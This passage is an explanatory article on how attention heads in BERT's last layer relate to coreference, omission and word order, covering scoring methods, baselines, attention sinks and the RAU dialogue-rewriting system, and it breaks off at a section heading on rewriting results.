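# What attention heads in the last layer of BERT encode: coreference, omission and word order

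## BERT, its attention heads and its last layer

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Its base version has 144 units called attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. *Self-Attention for Incomplete Utterance Rewriting* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported that most heads in the last layer put more weight on coreference and omission than on other relations between words, and attributed part of one head's behavior to its encoding of word order.

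Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing. In an example dialogue from Zhang and colleagues, "She" in the last line refers to the same person as "My daughter" in an earlier line. "My daughter" is the antecedent, the earlier expression that gives the pronoun its content. Omission means leaving out words that the context supplies; linguists call its grammatical form ellipsis. In another of their dialogues, someone asks about the weather in Shenzhen, hears that it keeps raining heavily, and answers only "why is this". To make sense on its own, the reply would have to name Shenzhen. Word order can change meaning, as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. A word-order signal is any part of a head's behaviour that depends on where the words are and not only on which words they are.

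### From text to vectors

BERT is a transformer, the type of neural network introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words stay whole, while "flightless" splits into "flight" and "##less", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. Two special tokens are added to the text. [CLS] goes at the start of every input, and [SEP] goes at the end of each of the input's one or two stretches of text.

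Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for the stretch of text it belongs to, and one for its position. The attention computation compares tokens pair by pair and doesn't otherwise take their positions into account, so without the position vector "dog" would end up with the same vector in both sentences about the cat.

Pretraining used two tasks and about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In the first task, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict the original tokens at those positions. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random word, and leaves 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues give the example "my dog is hairy", which can become "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is apple", or stay the same. Because the model may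 also have to predict tokens that aren't masked, training favours a vector at every position that reflects the context.

The second task is next-sentence prediction. The model receives two passages and has to classify the second as either the real continuation of the first or a random extract. Each case occurs half the time. For example, "the man went to the store" may be paired with its real continuation, "he bought a gallon of milk", or with a random extract, "penguins are flightless birds".

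Neither of BERT's pretraining tasks has labels for pronouns, antecedents or gaps. If a head's attention in pretrained BERT matches coreference links, that is a by-product of learning to predict words and sentence pairs. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, can add to this pattern or overwrite it, because it changes all the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues examined a Chinese BERT that they had fine-tuned for rewriting dialogue, whereas most of what researchers know about BERT's heads comes from the English model.

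### How a head computes its weights

An attention head takes one vector per token and multiplies each by three learned matrices. The results are a query, a key and a value, and in BERT-base each of them has 64 numbers. The query of token *i* meets the key of every token *j* in a dot product, and the head turns the resulting scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

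Here *n* is the number of tokens and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of each key. In BERT-base *d<sub>k</sub>* is 64, so the scores are divided by √64 = 8. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that long vectors would otherwise give very large dot products, which stall learning. The softmax converts the scores into weights. The weight α<sub>ij</sub>, between 0 and 1, is the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to token *j*. The head's output for token *i* is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares.

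An example is the row of weights for "she" in the sentence "Ann says she won". The numbers below are invented, and the keys have length 4 so that the divisor is 2. The query of "she" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
| Ann | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.467 |
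| says | (2, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
| she | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.172 |
| won | (−1, 0, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
| [SEP] | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.172 |

The exponentials add up to 15.83, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Almost half of the new vector for "she" therefore comes from the value of "Ann", which might suggest coreference. The row for "Ann" is computed separately, with its own query, and its weight on "she" could be tiny. Unlike left-to-right models, BERT allows weights in both directions, so a link between a pronoun and its antecedent can show up in either row or in both.

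The softmax makes every attention weight greater than zero, and the weights in each row sum to 1 even if the sentence contains nothing relevant to that row's token.

### Twelve heads and the end of the network

The twelve heads of a layer process the same input vectors in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs end to end, which gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token again, and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. It then adds the token's input vector and rescales the sum. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds the network's input to its output and rescales again. Only the attention heads move information between positions.

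Because the joining step is linear, each head's contribution can be separated from the others. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) write what a head adds to token *i* as the sum over *j* of α<sub>ij</sub>*f*(x<sub>j</sub>), where *f*(x<sub>j</sub>) is the vector of token *j* after the value matrix and that head's part of the joining matrix have acted on it. A large weight α<sub>ij</sub> can still make a small contribution if the vector it multiplies is short.

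Layer 12 receives the output of layer 11 and produces the model's final vectors. In pretraining, the final vectors at the positions picked for prediction feed a softmax over the whole vocabulary, and the final vector of [CLS] feeds the next-sentence decision. Pretraining does not use the other final vectors. In the eleven lower layers, by contrast, every token's vector influences every other token one layer up. A row of attention weights in layer 12 can therefore affect the pretraining loss only if it belongs to [CLS] or to a picked token, and for a picked token it serves to recover the word at that same position. If "she" is picked but left unmasked, the model must predict "she", and the identity of the antecedent is of limited help.

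Fine-tuning replaces these outputs with others, and the layers nearest the output tend to change most. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) compared BERT's attention weights before and after fine-tuning on seven language-understanding tasks in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. On six of them, the last two layers changed more than any others. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies, also describes the final layers as the most task-specific. A pattern in the last layer of a fine-tuned model may therefore reflect the fine-tuning task more than what the model learned from books and Wikipedia.

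Attention weights are also harder to interpret in layer 12 because each vector has by then been through eleven rounds of averaging. In layer 1, the vectors still stand for single tokens in their positions, so it is nearly right to draw the row for "she" as a line from one word to another. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing on 408 examples from a corpus of paraphrases by computing how strongly a small change in each input token alters a given vector in a later layer. A token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total influence on its vector after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. For 30% of the tokens in the last two layers, another token influenced the vector more than the token at that position did.

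The original token can still usually be identified from its final vector, however. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to do this, choosing among the tokens of the same input, and it succeeded for 93% of them. So a weight in layer 12 from "she" to "daughter" connects two positions that are still recognisable as those words but whose vectors consist mostly of context. A large weight may carry information that "daughter" has picked up from its neighbours. A small weight does not show that the link is missing, since an earlier layer may already have added information about the daughter to the vector at "she".

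### What the last layer looks like on the surface

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) gave the first detailed inventory of how BERT's heads behave. The researchers ran the pretrained English model on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, and recorded where each head's attention went. Their naming convention, in which 5-4 is the fourth head of layer 5, is still used. Much of the attention went to tokens with little or no meaning of their own. Early heads favoured [CLS], middle heads [SEP], and deep heads periods and commas, and often a single head gave more than half its attention to such tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP], which occurs twice per segment and would get about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens.

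Heads may attend to these tokens because they are available in nearly any text. Clark and colleagues point out that [CLS] and [SEP] occur in every input and are never masked during training. Periods and commas are the next most frequent tokens, apart from "the".

The [CLS] row looks quite different in the last layer. The entropy of a row, −Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> ln α<sub>ij</sub>, measures how widely its weight is spread. It is 0 when all the weight is on one token and ln *n* when the weight is spread evenly over all *n* tokens. For 128 tokens the maximum is about 4.85 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). In layer 12 the average for [CLS] was 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues link this broad attention to the next-sentence task, which depends on the final [CLS] vector and so requires a summary of the whole input.

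That breadth disappears under some kinds of fine-tuning. Kovaleva and colleagues looked at the same row in models fine-tuned for classification and found that its largest weights had shifted to [SEP] for most tasks and to punctuation for the other three. They also sorted attention maps, the full grids of weights for one head and one input, into five recurring patterns: vertical stripes, where all tokens put weight on the same few special tokens; diagonals, where each token puts weight on its neighbours; mixtures of stripes and diagonals; blocks confined to one of the two sentences; and a heterogeneous class for everything else. To estimate the proportions, they labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a classifier on them. The heterogeneous class, which is the most likely to contain linguistic relations, made up between 32% and 61% of the maps, depending on the task. The researchers stress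 that this is an upper bound on the share of heads that could be informative.

In 2019, Clark and colleagues measured how far the weights of each pair of heads differed and found that heads in the same layer were often similar. If most of the twelve heads in the last layer show the same tendency, that may therefore amount to rather fewer than twelve independent pieces of evidence.

### Attention that does nothing

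When a head specialises in one relation, many tokens have no part in that relation, but their attention weights must still sum to 1. Clark and colleagues proposed that [SEP] then serves as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that has no effect. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

They considered a rival explanation, that [SEP] collects information about its whole segment for other heads to use. If so, attention from [SEP] should spread over the segment, but more than 90% of it went to [SEP] tokens. They also used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each attention weight would alter the model's error in predicting masked words. From layer 5 onwards, where the weights on [SEP] become large, their gradients become very small. Both results favour the no-op explanation, though gradients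 measure only the effect of slight changes and don't show what would happen if the weight on [SEP] were removed entirely.

A head can give a token a large weight but add little from it to the output if the token's transformed vector is short. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9 and the transformed vector of [SEP] has length 0.1. The product has length 0.09, less than the 0.1 that an ordinary word with weight 0.1 and vector length 1 would add. Kobayashi and colleagues ran this calculation on nearly the same Wikipedia segments and found that [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation generally contributed little despite their large weights. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so heads that gave it more weight also tended to give it a shorter vector. Zhang and colleagues reported the average raw weight for each relation, which doesn't account for these lengths.

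For periods and commas, the tokens that dominate the deep layers, the correlation was only −0.25, but a the attention they receive can be partly explained by another result. Brunner and colleagues proved that a head's weights are not unique when the input has more tokens than the head has dimensions, which in BERT-base means more than 64. The transformed vectors of 128 tokens, for example, span at most 64 dimensions, so some are combinations of others, and infinitely many sets of weights produce exactly the same output. Subtracting the part of the weights that cancels out leaves what Brunner and colleagues call effective attention. In effective attention, the peak on [SEP] in the middle layers disappears, and so does the sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12. Periods and commas still keep more effective attention than [CLS] and [SEP] do, so attention to them still has some effect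 on the output. For inputs of up to 64 tokens, which would include many short dialogues, this cancellation is not guaranteed, and effective and raw attention generally coincide.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) investigated why BERT produces a few extremely large internal values, which make the model hard to compress. In a fine-tuned BERT-base, more than 97% of these outliers in layers 10 and 11 occurred at [SEP], periods and commas. The head associated with the worst outliers gave nearly all its attention to those tokens while keeping their value vectors small. They argue that because a softmax never outputs an exact zero, training has to drive the attention scores ever further apart to bring the head's update close to zero, and this produces the outliers. They then pretrained BERT with a modified softmax that can reach zero. With the best setting,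 the largest internal value fell from about 735 to about 20, and the model predicted masked words slightly better. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis because it comes from changing the network, not only from measuring it.

The phenomenon turned out to be general, and researchers now use the term attention sink for a token that attracts a disproportionate share of attention although it carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of it and counts [SEP] and [CLS] in BERT among the documented cases. In many large language models the sink is the first token of the text. It is now less certain that the sink always does nothing. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images along with text, mentions the no-op reading but also cites recent analysis in which the sink carries global information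 that shapes the output. That work concerns the first token in a different family of models, and the measurements for [SEP] in BERT still suggest a no-op. This conclusion should not be extended to every special token. [CLS] in the last layer is the obvious exception, because pretraining uses its final vector for a separate task.

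## How a head is matched to a linguistic relation

To test whether a head tracks a relation, such as the link from a verb to its object, researchers run the model on text in which that relation is already marked. They then compare the marks with the head's attention weights.

### From labelled text to a grid of words

The relation labels come from human annotators or from a parser, a program that analyses grammar. Clark and colleagues used annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles for grammatical relations and a separate annotated collection for coreference. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied a translation model and used a parser to label the sentences. Using a parser takes less human work, but its mistakes affect the scores. Annotation also follows conventions that a head's attention may not match. For possessives, head 7-6 in BERT picked out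 the "'s", while the annotators had marked the noun before it. Clark and colleagues counted the "'s" as correct.

The model processes each text once, without further training, and the researchers save one grid of weights per head. The labels apply to whole words, but about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data were split into several tokens. The researchers therefore summed the weights to the tokens of a split word and averaged the weights from them. For example, if "birds" gives 0.2 to "flight" and 0.1 to "##less", it gives 0.3 to "flightless". If "flight" gives 0.5 to "birds" and "##less" gives it 0.1, "flightless" gives the average, 0.3, to "birds". Each row of the grid still sums to 1.

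Researchers must also decide how to treat [CLS] and [SEP], which often receive most of a word's attention but have no linguistic relation to any word. Clark and colleagues ignored both tokens when they identified which word each word attended to most, and report that this made little difference for most heads. Ignoring them can greatly change scores that depend on the size of the attention weights.

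### Three scores that can disagree

Let *R* be the set of labelled pairs (*i*, *j*), *Q* the set of words *i* that have a labelled partner, and *W* the ordinary words of the sentence, without special tokens. Three scores are in common use:

$$\text{average weight} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\alpha_{ij}$$

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{number of } i \in Q \text{ whose most-attended other word in } W \text{ is a labelled partner}}{|Q|}$$

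$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{j\in W}\alpha_{ij}}$$

Zhang et al. used the average weight. Kovaleva et al. used a variant that includes only the largest weight on a labelled pair from each sentence. Clark et al. and Voita et al. used the hit rate.

In the sentence "Birds rarely sing when winter ends", the relation from subject to verb links "Birds" to "sing" and "winter" to "ends". Here are the two relevant rows for three invented heads.

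| Head | Row | Birds | rarely | sing | when | winter | ends | [CLS] + [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Birds | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| A | winter | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | Birds | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | winter | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | Birds | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
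| C | winter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

For head A, the average weight is (0.70 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.40. It finds one verb of two, and its share is 0.80 / 1.80 = 0.44. The same sums for the other heads give:

| Head | Average weight | Hit rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 50% | 0.44 |
| B | 0.20 | 100% | 0.25 |
| C | 0.11 | 50% | 0.55 |
| Attention spread evenly | 0.125 | – | 0.17 |

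Each score ranks a different head first. Head A has the best average weight because of one strong link. Head B has the best hit rate because it picks out both verbs, though only by narrow margins, which the hit rate ignores. Head C has the best share, with more than half of the weight it gives to ordinary words going to the right verb, although its average weight is lower than an even spread would give. The share can also make a head look better than it is, because when 99% of a row goes to [SEP], it describes only how the last 1% is distributed.

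In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) counted only attention weights above 0.3 and measured what fraction of them connected related pairs. They studied models trained on proteins, where amino acids take the place of words and the relation was contact in the folded molecule. In one BERT model, about 45% of the strong weights in head 12-4 joined amino acids in contact, compared with 1.3% of all possible pairs. A drawback of this method is that heads B and C would get no score. Vig and colleagues left out every head with fewer than 100 strong weights.

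### What a score has to beat

Many related words are a predictable distance apart. A rule that always picks the next word finds "ends" from "winter" but misses "sing" from "Birds", so it scores 50%, as high as heads A and C. For each relation, researchers find the distance that works best and use it as a fixed-offset baseline. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows why this baseline matters. One head in the study simply attended to the previous token, but it appeared to follow grammar because 42% of neighbouring tokens in the corpus were grammatically related.

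Another common baseline is a randomly initialised model, which has BERT's architecture but no training. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) compared both baselines with the larger version of BERT, which has 384 heads. The table gives the hit rate of the best head for each relation, in either direction.

| Relation | Trained BERT | Fixed offset | Random BERT |
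|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and object | 86.4% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Verb and subject | 60.7% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| Noun and determiner ("the key") | 96.3% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 62.6% | 57.6% | 11.8% |
| Noun and adjective | 84.0% | 78.7% | 11.1% |

The random model is easy to beat. It finds 11% of adjectives where a head finds 84%, but a rule that always picks the word at a fixed offset does almost as well as the head. Clark and colleagues saw the same in the base model for nouns that modify other nouns, where the best head scored 70.4% and the best offset 70.2%. For direct objects, the best head scored much higher than the best offset, 86.8% against 40.0%. Voita and colleagues called a head syntactic only if it beat the offset rule by at least 10%, a margin they chose themselves.

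Fixed offsets are of little use for coreference because a pronoun can be any distance from its antecedent. The usual baseline is the nearest candidate, the closest other expression that refers to something. Clark and colleagues also tried the nearest candidate with the same main word, which handles simple repetition. For relations of meaning, Kovaleva and colleagues instead excluded sentences in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart.

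Vig and colleagues found the random model too weak to be informative, because none of its weights exceeded 0.3. They instead shuffled the weights within each row of the trained model, which keeps each head as selective as the original but makes its selections arbitrary.

### The best of 144 heads

Suppose no head in BERT encodes a certain relation, and a researcher tests all 144 at the usual 5% threshold. About seven will pass by chance, since 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>144</sup>, or 99.9%. For the twelve heads of the last layer alone, that probability is 46%. Testing all 144 heads for ten relations in both directions takes 2,880 tests, with 144 false positives expected.

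The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00035. Vig and colleagues applied it because they reported the highest-scoring heads. Another remedy is to shuffle the labels many times, record the best score of any head each time, and require a real score to exceed 95% of these maxima. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) did this for the language model Qwen-7B, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Twelve heads passed the threshold of 0.821, and the best reached 0.840. That head failed a more traditional test, which requires a score above the mean of the head's own shuffled scores plus two standard deviations. A few extreme values had raised that threshold to 0.924.

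Correcting for multiple tests does not remove a systematic error. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect repeated words. Four of the 144 heads easily passed the Bonferroni threshold, but when he held text length constant, one of them turned out to attend to all earlier text, repeated or not. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) notes that "a ranking of 1,600 heads always has a top". Its procedure for measuring the importance of heads marked 591 as significant at places in a text that required no decision from the model, even after correction for multiple tests. After the researchers subtracted each head's score at such places, the same check marked none.

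The lead of BERT's best heads on direct objects is far too large to be explained by selecting the best heads. Selection can mislead when differences are small, test sets are small, or tables list only the best head.

### A statistical test of head roles

*The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) objected that each study used its own score and cut-off, and that averages can hide large differences between inputs. It proposed one score for all roles. Each token has a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with a given role should attend to. For a local head, for example, the sieve contains the neighbours within two positions. The score is the average weight on the sieve divided by the average weight on all tokens. In a text of 20 tokens the average weight is 1/20 = 0.05, so a head that gives 0.2 to each token in the sieve scores 4.

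They pretrained a BERT-base and fine-tuned it separately for four tasks: two on paraphrase, one on sentiment and one on matching questions to answers. For each task, they computed the scores on 1,000 inputs. They assigned a role to a head if a one-tailed test at the 5% level showed that its mean score was above 3. The four roles were local, syntactic, block (attention within the same sentence) and delimiter (attention to [CLS] or [SEP]).

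On average, 73% of heads had the delimiter role, and 9% had none of the four roles. Of the syntactic heads, 71% were also local, as expected if grammatically related words are often neighbours. Many heads in the middle layers had several roles, and one had eight of the nine subtypes. In the last three layers, delimiter heads were often the only ones with any role. These results do not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because coreference was not among the roles, but they make the last layer an unlikely place to find grammar.

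Pande and colleagues tested each head and role separately and describe no correction for the 576 tests per model. This probably affects few assignments, because only 1.8% of the *p*-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95. The threshold of 3 is a bigger problem because the average weight a token in the sieve needs to reach it falls from 0.15 in a text of 20 tokens to 0.03 in a text of 100. The test also has no positional baseline, so it can't distinguish a head that follows grammar from one that attends to neighbouring tokens.

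### Classifiers trained on single heads

All these methods use the weights directly. In *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, Jo and Myaeng (2020) instead used each head's output vector at [CLS], training a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to predict a property of the sentence from it. They tested seven models, including BERT-base, on ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. They then joined the outputs of the twelve best heads into one vector, the same length as a whole layer's output. They selected these heads on separate validation data to avoid favoring heads that had scored well by chance.

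| Property to predict (BERT-base, accuracy in %) | Last layer | Best layer | Best twelve heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 58.0 | 87.8 | 95.0 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 25.2 | 25.2 | 73.1 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 78.1 | 78.1 | 88.3 |
| Whether the subject is plural | 82.0 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 65.5 | 65.9 | 74.6 |

The heads that helped most with swapped words were in the upper layers, whereas sentence length was easiest to read from lower ones. Heads that did well on grammatical tasks also tended to do well on tasks about meaning, so they did not separate cleanly into two groups. The comparison favours the selected heads somewhat, since they can come from twelve different layers. The classifiers read only [CLS], so they detect properties of the whole sentence but don't show which words a head connects.

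Clark and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, using the combined attention weights of all 144 heads. It was right for 61% of words, and for 77% when it also received word vectors. A classifier given only the word vectors and the distance between words was right for 58%. Accuracy was 30% with attention from a BERT whose weights were random apart from its word and position vectors.

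Random networks can be much stronger competitors in other tasks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), classifiers read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than chance. But none of the layers differed significantly from 100 randomly reinitialised versions of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. A random network passes on much of the information in its input, and a trained classifier can pick it up. (The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment that found "responses" to human emotions in a dead fish, for want of a correction for multiple tests.)

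### Heads with several functions

Some heads match more than one linguistic relation, although a label like "the coreference head" assumes only one. Voita and colleagues already counted some heads under two grammatical relations. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) likewise reports heads in current language models that serve several relations, across different languages and translation problems.

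The clearest example comes from the AI company Anthropic. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing what a head does across ordinary text and applies it to the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had described one of the model's heads as measuring line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, the same head also attended from later to earlier pieces of years ("776" to "1" in 1776) and of long words ("ability" to "interpret"). These three behaviours accounted for most of what the researchers saw. The head's queries, keys and outputs also fell into three separate clusters when projected onto the few directions in which they varied most. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a hint, not proof, but are fairly confident that the head has three unrelated functions. Even this description was incomplete, since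 the head responded strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986 when they tested one year after another.

Text labeled only for coreference can show that a head connects pronouns with antecedents, but not what else it connects, just as a test set built around line breaks would never have revealed the years. Some heads have a single function, however. Another head in the same model was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, yet none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The researchers' best guess is that it has one broader function, finding content the model has marked as relevant.

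Conversely, one function can be spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) broke attention layers down into learned units and found that about a quarter of them were spread over more than one head. Luger and colleagues suspect that such functions exist but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. If they exist, tests of single heads would miss them.

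A third case in *HeadVis* is directly relevant to deep layers. A head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in "a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". The later head responded to a country that didn't fit the others. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. No annotator would have labelled that pair, and it would count as noise in every score based on word pairs.

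### Three senses of "encode"

Researchers who write that a head "encodes" a relation may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the head's attention weights match the relation, which requires a score on labelled text that beats the relevant baselines. A stronger claim is that a trained classifier can predict the relation better from the head than from an untrained network. The strongest is that the model uses the head for the relation. Supporting this claim requires removing or altering the head and testing whether the model's handling of the relation changes.

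A head's attention weights may match a linguistic relation and still add almost nothing to the output. Similarly, a classifier may decode information that the rest of the network doesn't use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists confusion between what a classifier can decode and what a network computes as one of the field's main sources of error. In philosophy, Harding similarly proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity represents something only if the system uses the information for its task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts closely related conditions.

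A model can also use a head whose attention weights match no labelled relation. The head that attended to "a", for example, could matter a great deal to the model's predictions.

Vig and colleagues describe their analyses as purely associative. Clark and colleagues consider it an important finding when a head has learned a relation, even if the model doesn't always use that head in a later task. The average weights that Zhang and colleagues reported for the last layer are likewise evidence of an association with coreference and omission, provided the weights exceed what position and chance would produce.

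## The study behind the claim: rewriting incomplete dialogue from the last layer's attention

Zhang and colleagues set out to build a program for incomplete utterance rewriting, which means turning a line of dialogue into one that makes sense without the lines before it. Their observations about attention heads fill one paragraph and two figures of a short engineering paper. The program reads its answers from the attention weights of BERT's last layer and trains those weights in the process, which affects what we can learn from its heads.

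### The task and its data

In the Shenzhen dialogue, the correct rewriting of 为什么这样 ("Why is this") is 深圳为什么最近一直下暴雨, roughly "Why has it been raining so heavily in Shenzhen recently?" It replaces "this" with the words about rain from the previous line, a change Zhang and colleagues count as coreference. It also adds "Shenzhen" at the front, which they count as omission.

Such lines are very common in Chinese, where speakers can freely drop subjects and objects. Su, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling with Utterance ReWriter*, examined 2,000 conversations from social media and found coreference in 33.5% of the lines, omission in 52.4% and neither in 29.7%. About 16% therefore had both. Rewriting helps programs that process one line at a time. When Su and colleagues added a rewriter to a customer-facing chatbot, its precision in recognising what users wanted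 rose from 80.8% to 89.9%. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), a paper on analysing recorded calls, still assumes that programs that process a conversation afterwards work better with a rewritten version than with the raw one.

Su and colleagues also had annotators write complete versions of incomplete lines, creating a dataset known as REWRITE. The version that later researchers use has 18,000 dialogues for training and 2,000 for development. It has no test set, so the published scores come from the development set. The dialogues are short, with an average of 17.7 characters of context and 6.5 in the last line. Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can produce the same output when the input is longer than 64 tokens, and these dialogues are well below that length. Zhang and colleagues also used RESTORATION-200K, a Chinese dataset of about 200,000 dialogues with slightly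 longer lines.

### From attention weights to edits

A rewritten line usually keeps most of the original, so a program can edit the line instead of composing a new one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Incomplete Utterance Rewriting as Semantic Segmentation*, introduced a system called RUN that does this with a grid. Each row stands for a word of the context, each column for a word of the last line, and the program labels every cell Substitute, Insert or None. For the Shenzhen dialogue, the correct labels are:

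| Context | 为什么 ("why") | 这样 ("this") |
|---|---|---|
| 深圳 ("Shenzhen") | Insert before | None |
| 的天气怎么样 ("how is the weather") | None | None |
| 最近一直下暴雨 ("it keeps raining heavily recently") | None | Substitute |

Chinese BERT treats each character as a token, so the actual grid has 15 × 5 = 75 cells, excluding special tokens. Fourteen are Substitute (the seven characters about rain times the two for "this"). Two are Insert, because that label applies only to the first character of "why". The other 59 are None. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, None made up nearly 90% of all cells.

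Liu and colleagues derived the cell labels automatically by comparing the original and rewritten lines, which are all the datasets contain. Their procedure finds the longest sequence of words that both lines share, here "why". It labels words added in place of deleted ones as substitutions and any other added words as insertions. The scheme therefore treats every replacement an annotator made as "coreference" and every insertion as "omission".

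RUN fills in the grid by comparing the vector of each context word with the vector of each word in the last line, using three measures of similarity. Zhang and colleagues replaced these similarities with attention weights and named their system RAU, for Rewritten Attention U-Net.

BERT reads the context, with *M* tokens, and the last line, with *N* tokens, as one text. Each head of layer 12 produces a grid of weights with *M* + *N* rows and columns, which divides into four blocks:

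$$A^{(h)} = \begin{pmatrix} A^{(h)}_{cc} & A^{(h)}_{cx} \\ A^{(h)}_{xc} & A^{(h)}_{xx} \end{pmatrix}$$

The letter *c* stands for the context and *x* for the last line. The block *A<sub>cx</sub>* contains the weights that context tokens give to the last line, and *A<sub>xc</sub>* contains the weights that last-line tokens give to the context. RAU discards the other two blocks, which hold weights within the context and within the last line. It transposes *A<sub>xc</sub>* so that both remaining blocks have *M* rows and *N* columns, and stacks them. Twelve heads with two blocks each give 24 numbers for every pair of words.

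The stack has the format of an image with 24 colour channels, and a U-Net assigns a label to each cell. A U-Net is a neural network that divides images into regions, such as biological cells and background in a microscope picture. It first shrinks the image in steps, so that each label can depend on a wide area, and then enlarges it to label every pixel. Finally, a simple procedure carries out the edits.

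Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a dialogue whose context contains "My daughter" and "eat napkins" and whose last line contains "She" and "What can I do". The cells that pair "My daughter" with "She" get the label Substitute, so "My daughter" replaces "She". The cells that pair "eat napkins" with the beginning of "What can I do" get the label Insert, so "eat napkins" goes in front of that phrase.

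RAU uses the last layer in an unusual way, taking only its attention weights. Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward network from layer 12, and their design does not use the layer's values, so the weights are the model's output. The objection that a large weight may multiply a very short vector does not apply to RAU, because it does not multiply the weights by the values. For the same reason, good results from RAU do not show that the last layer of ordinary BERT uses its weights to resolve pronouns or gaps.

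### How well the rewriting works

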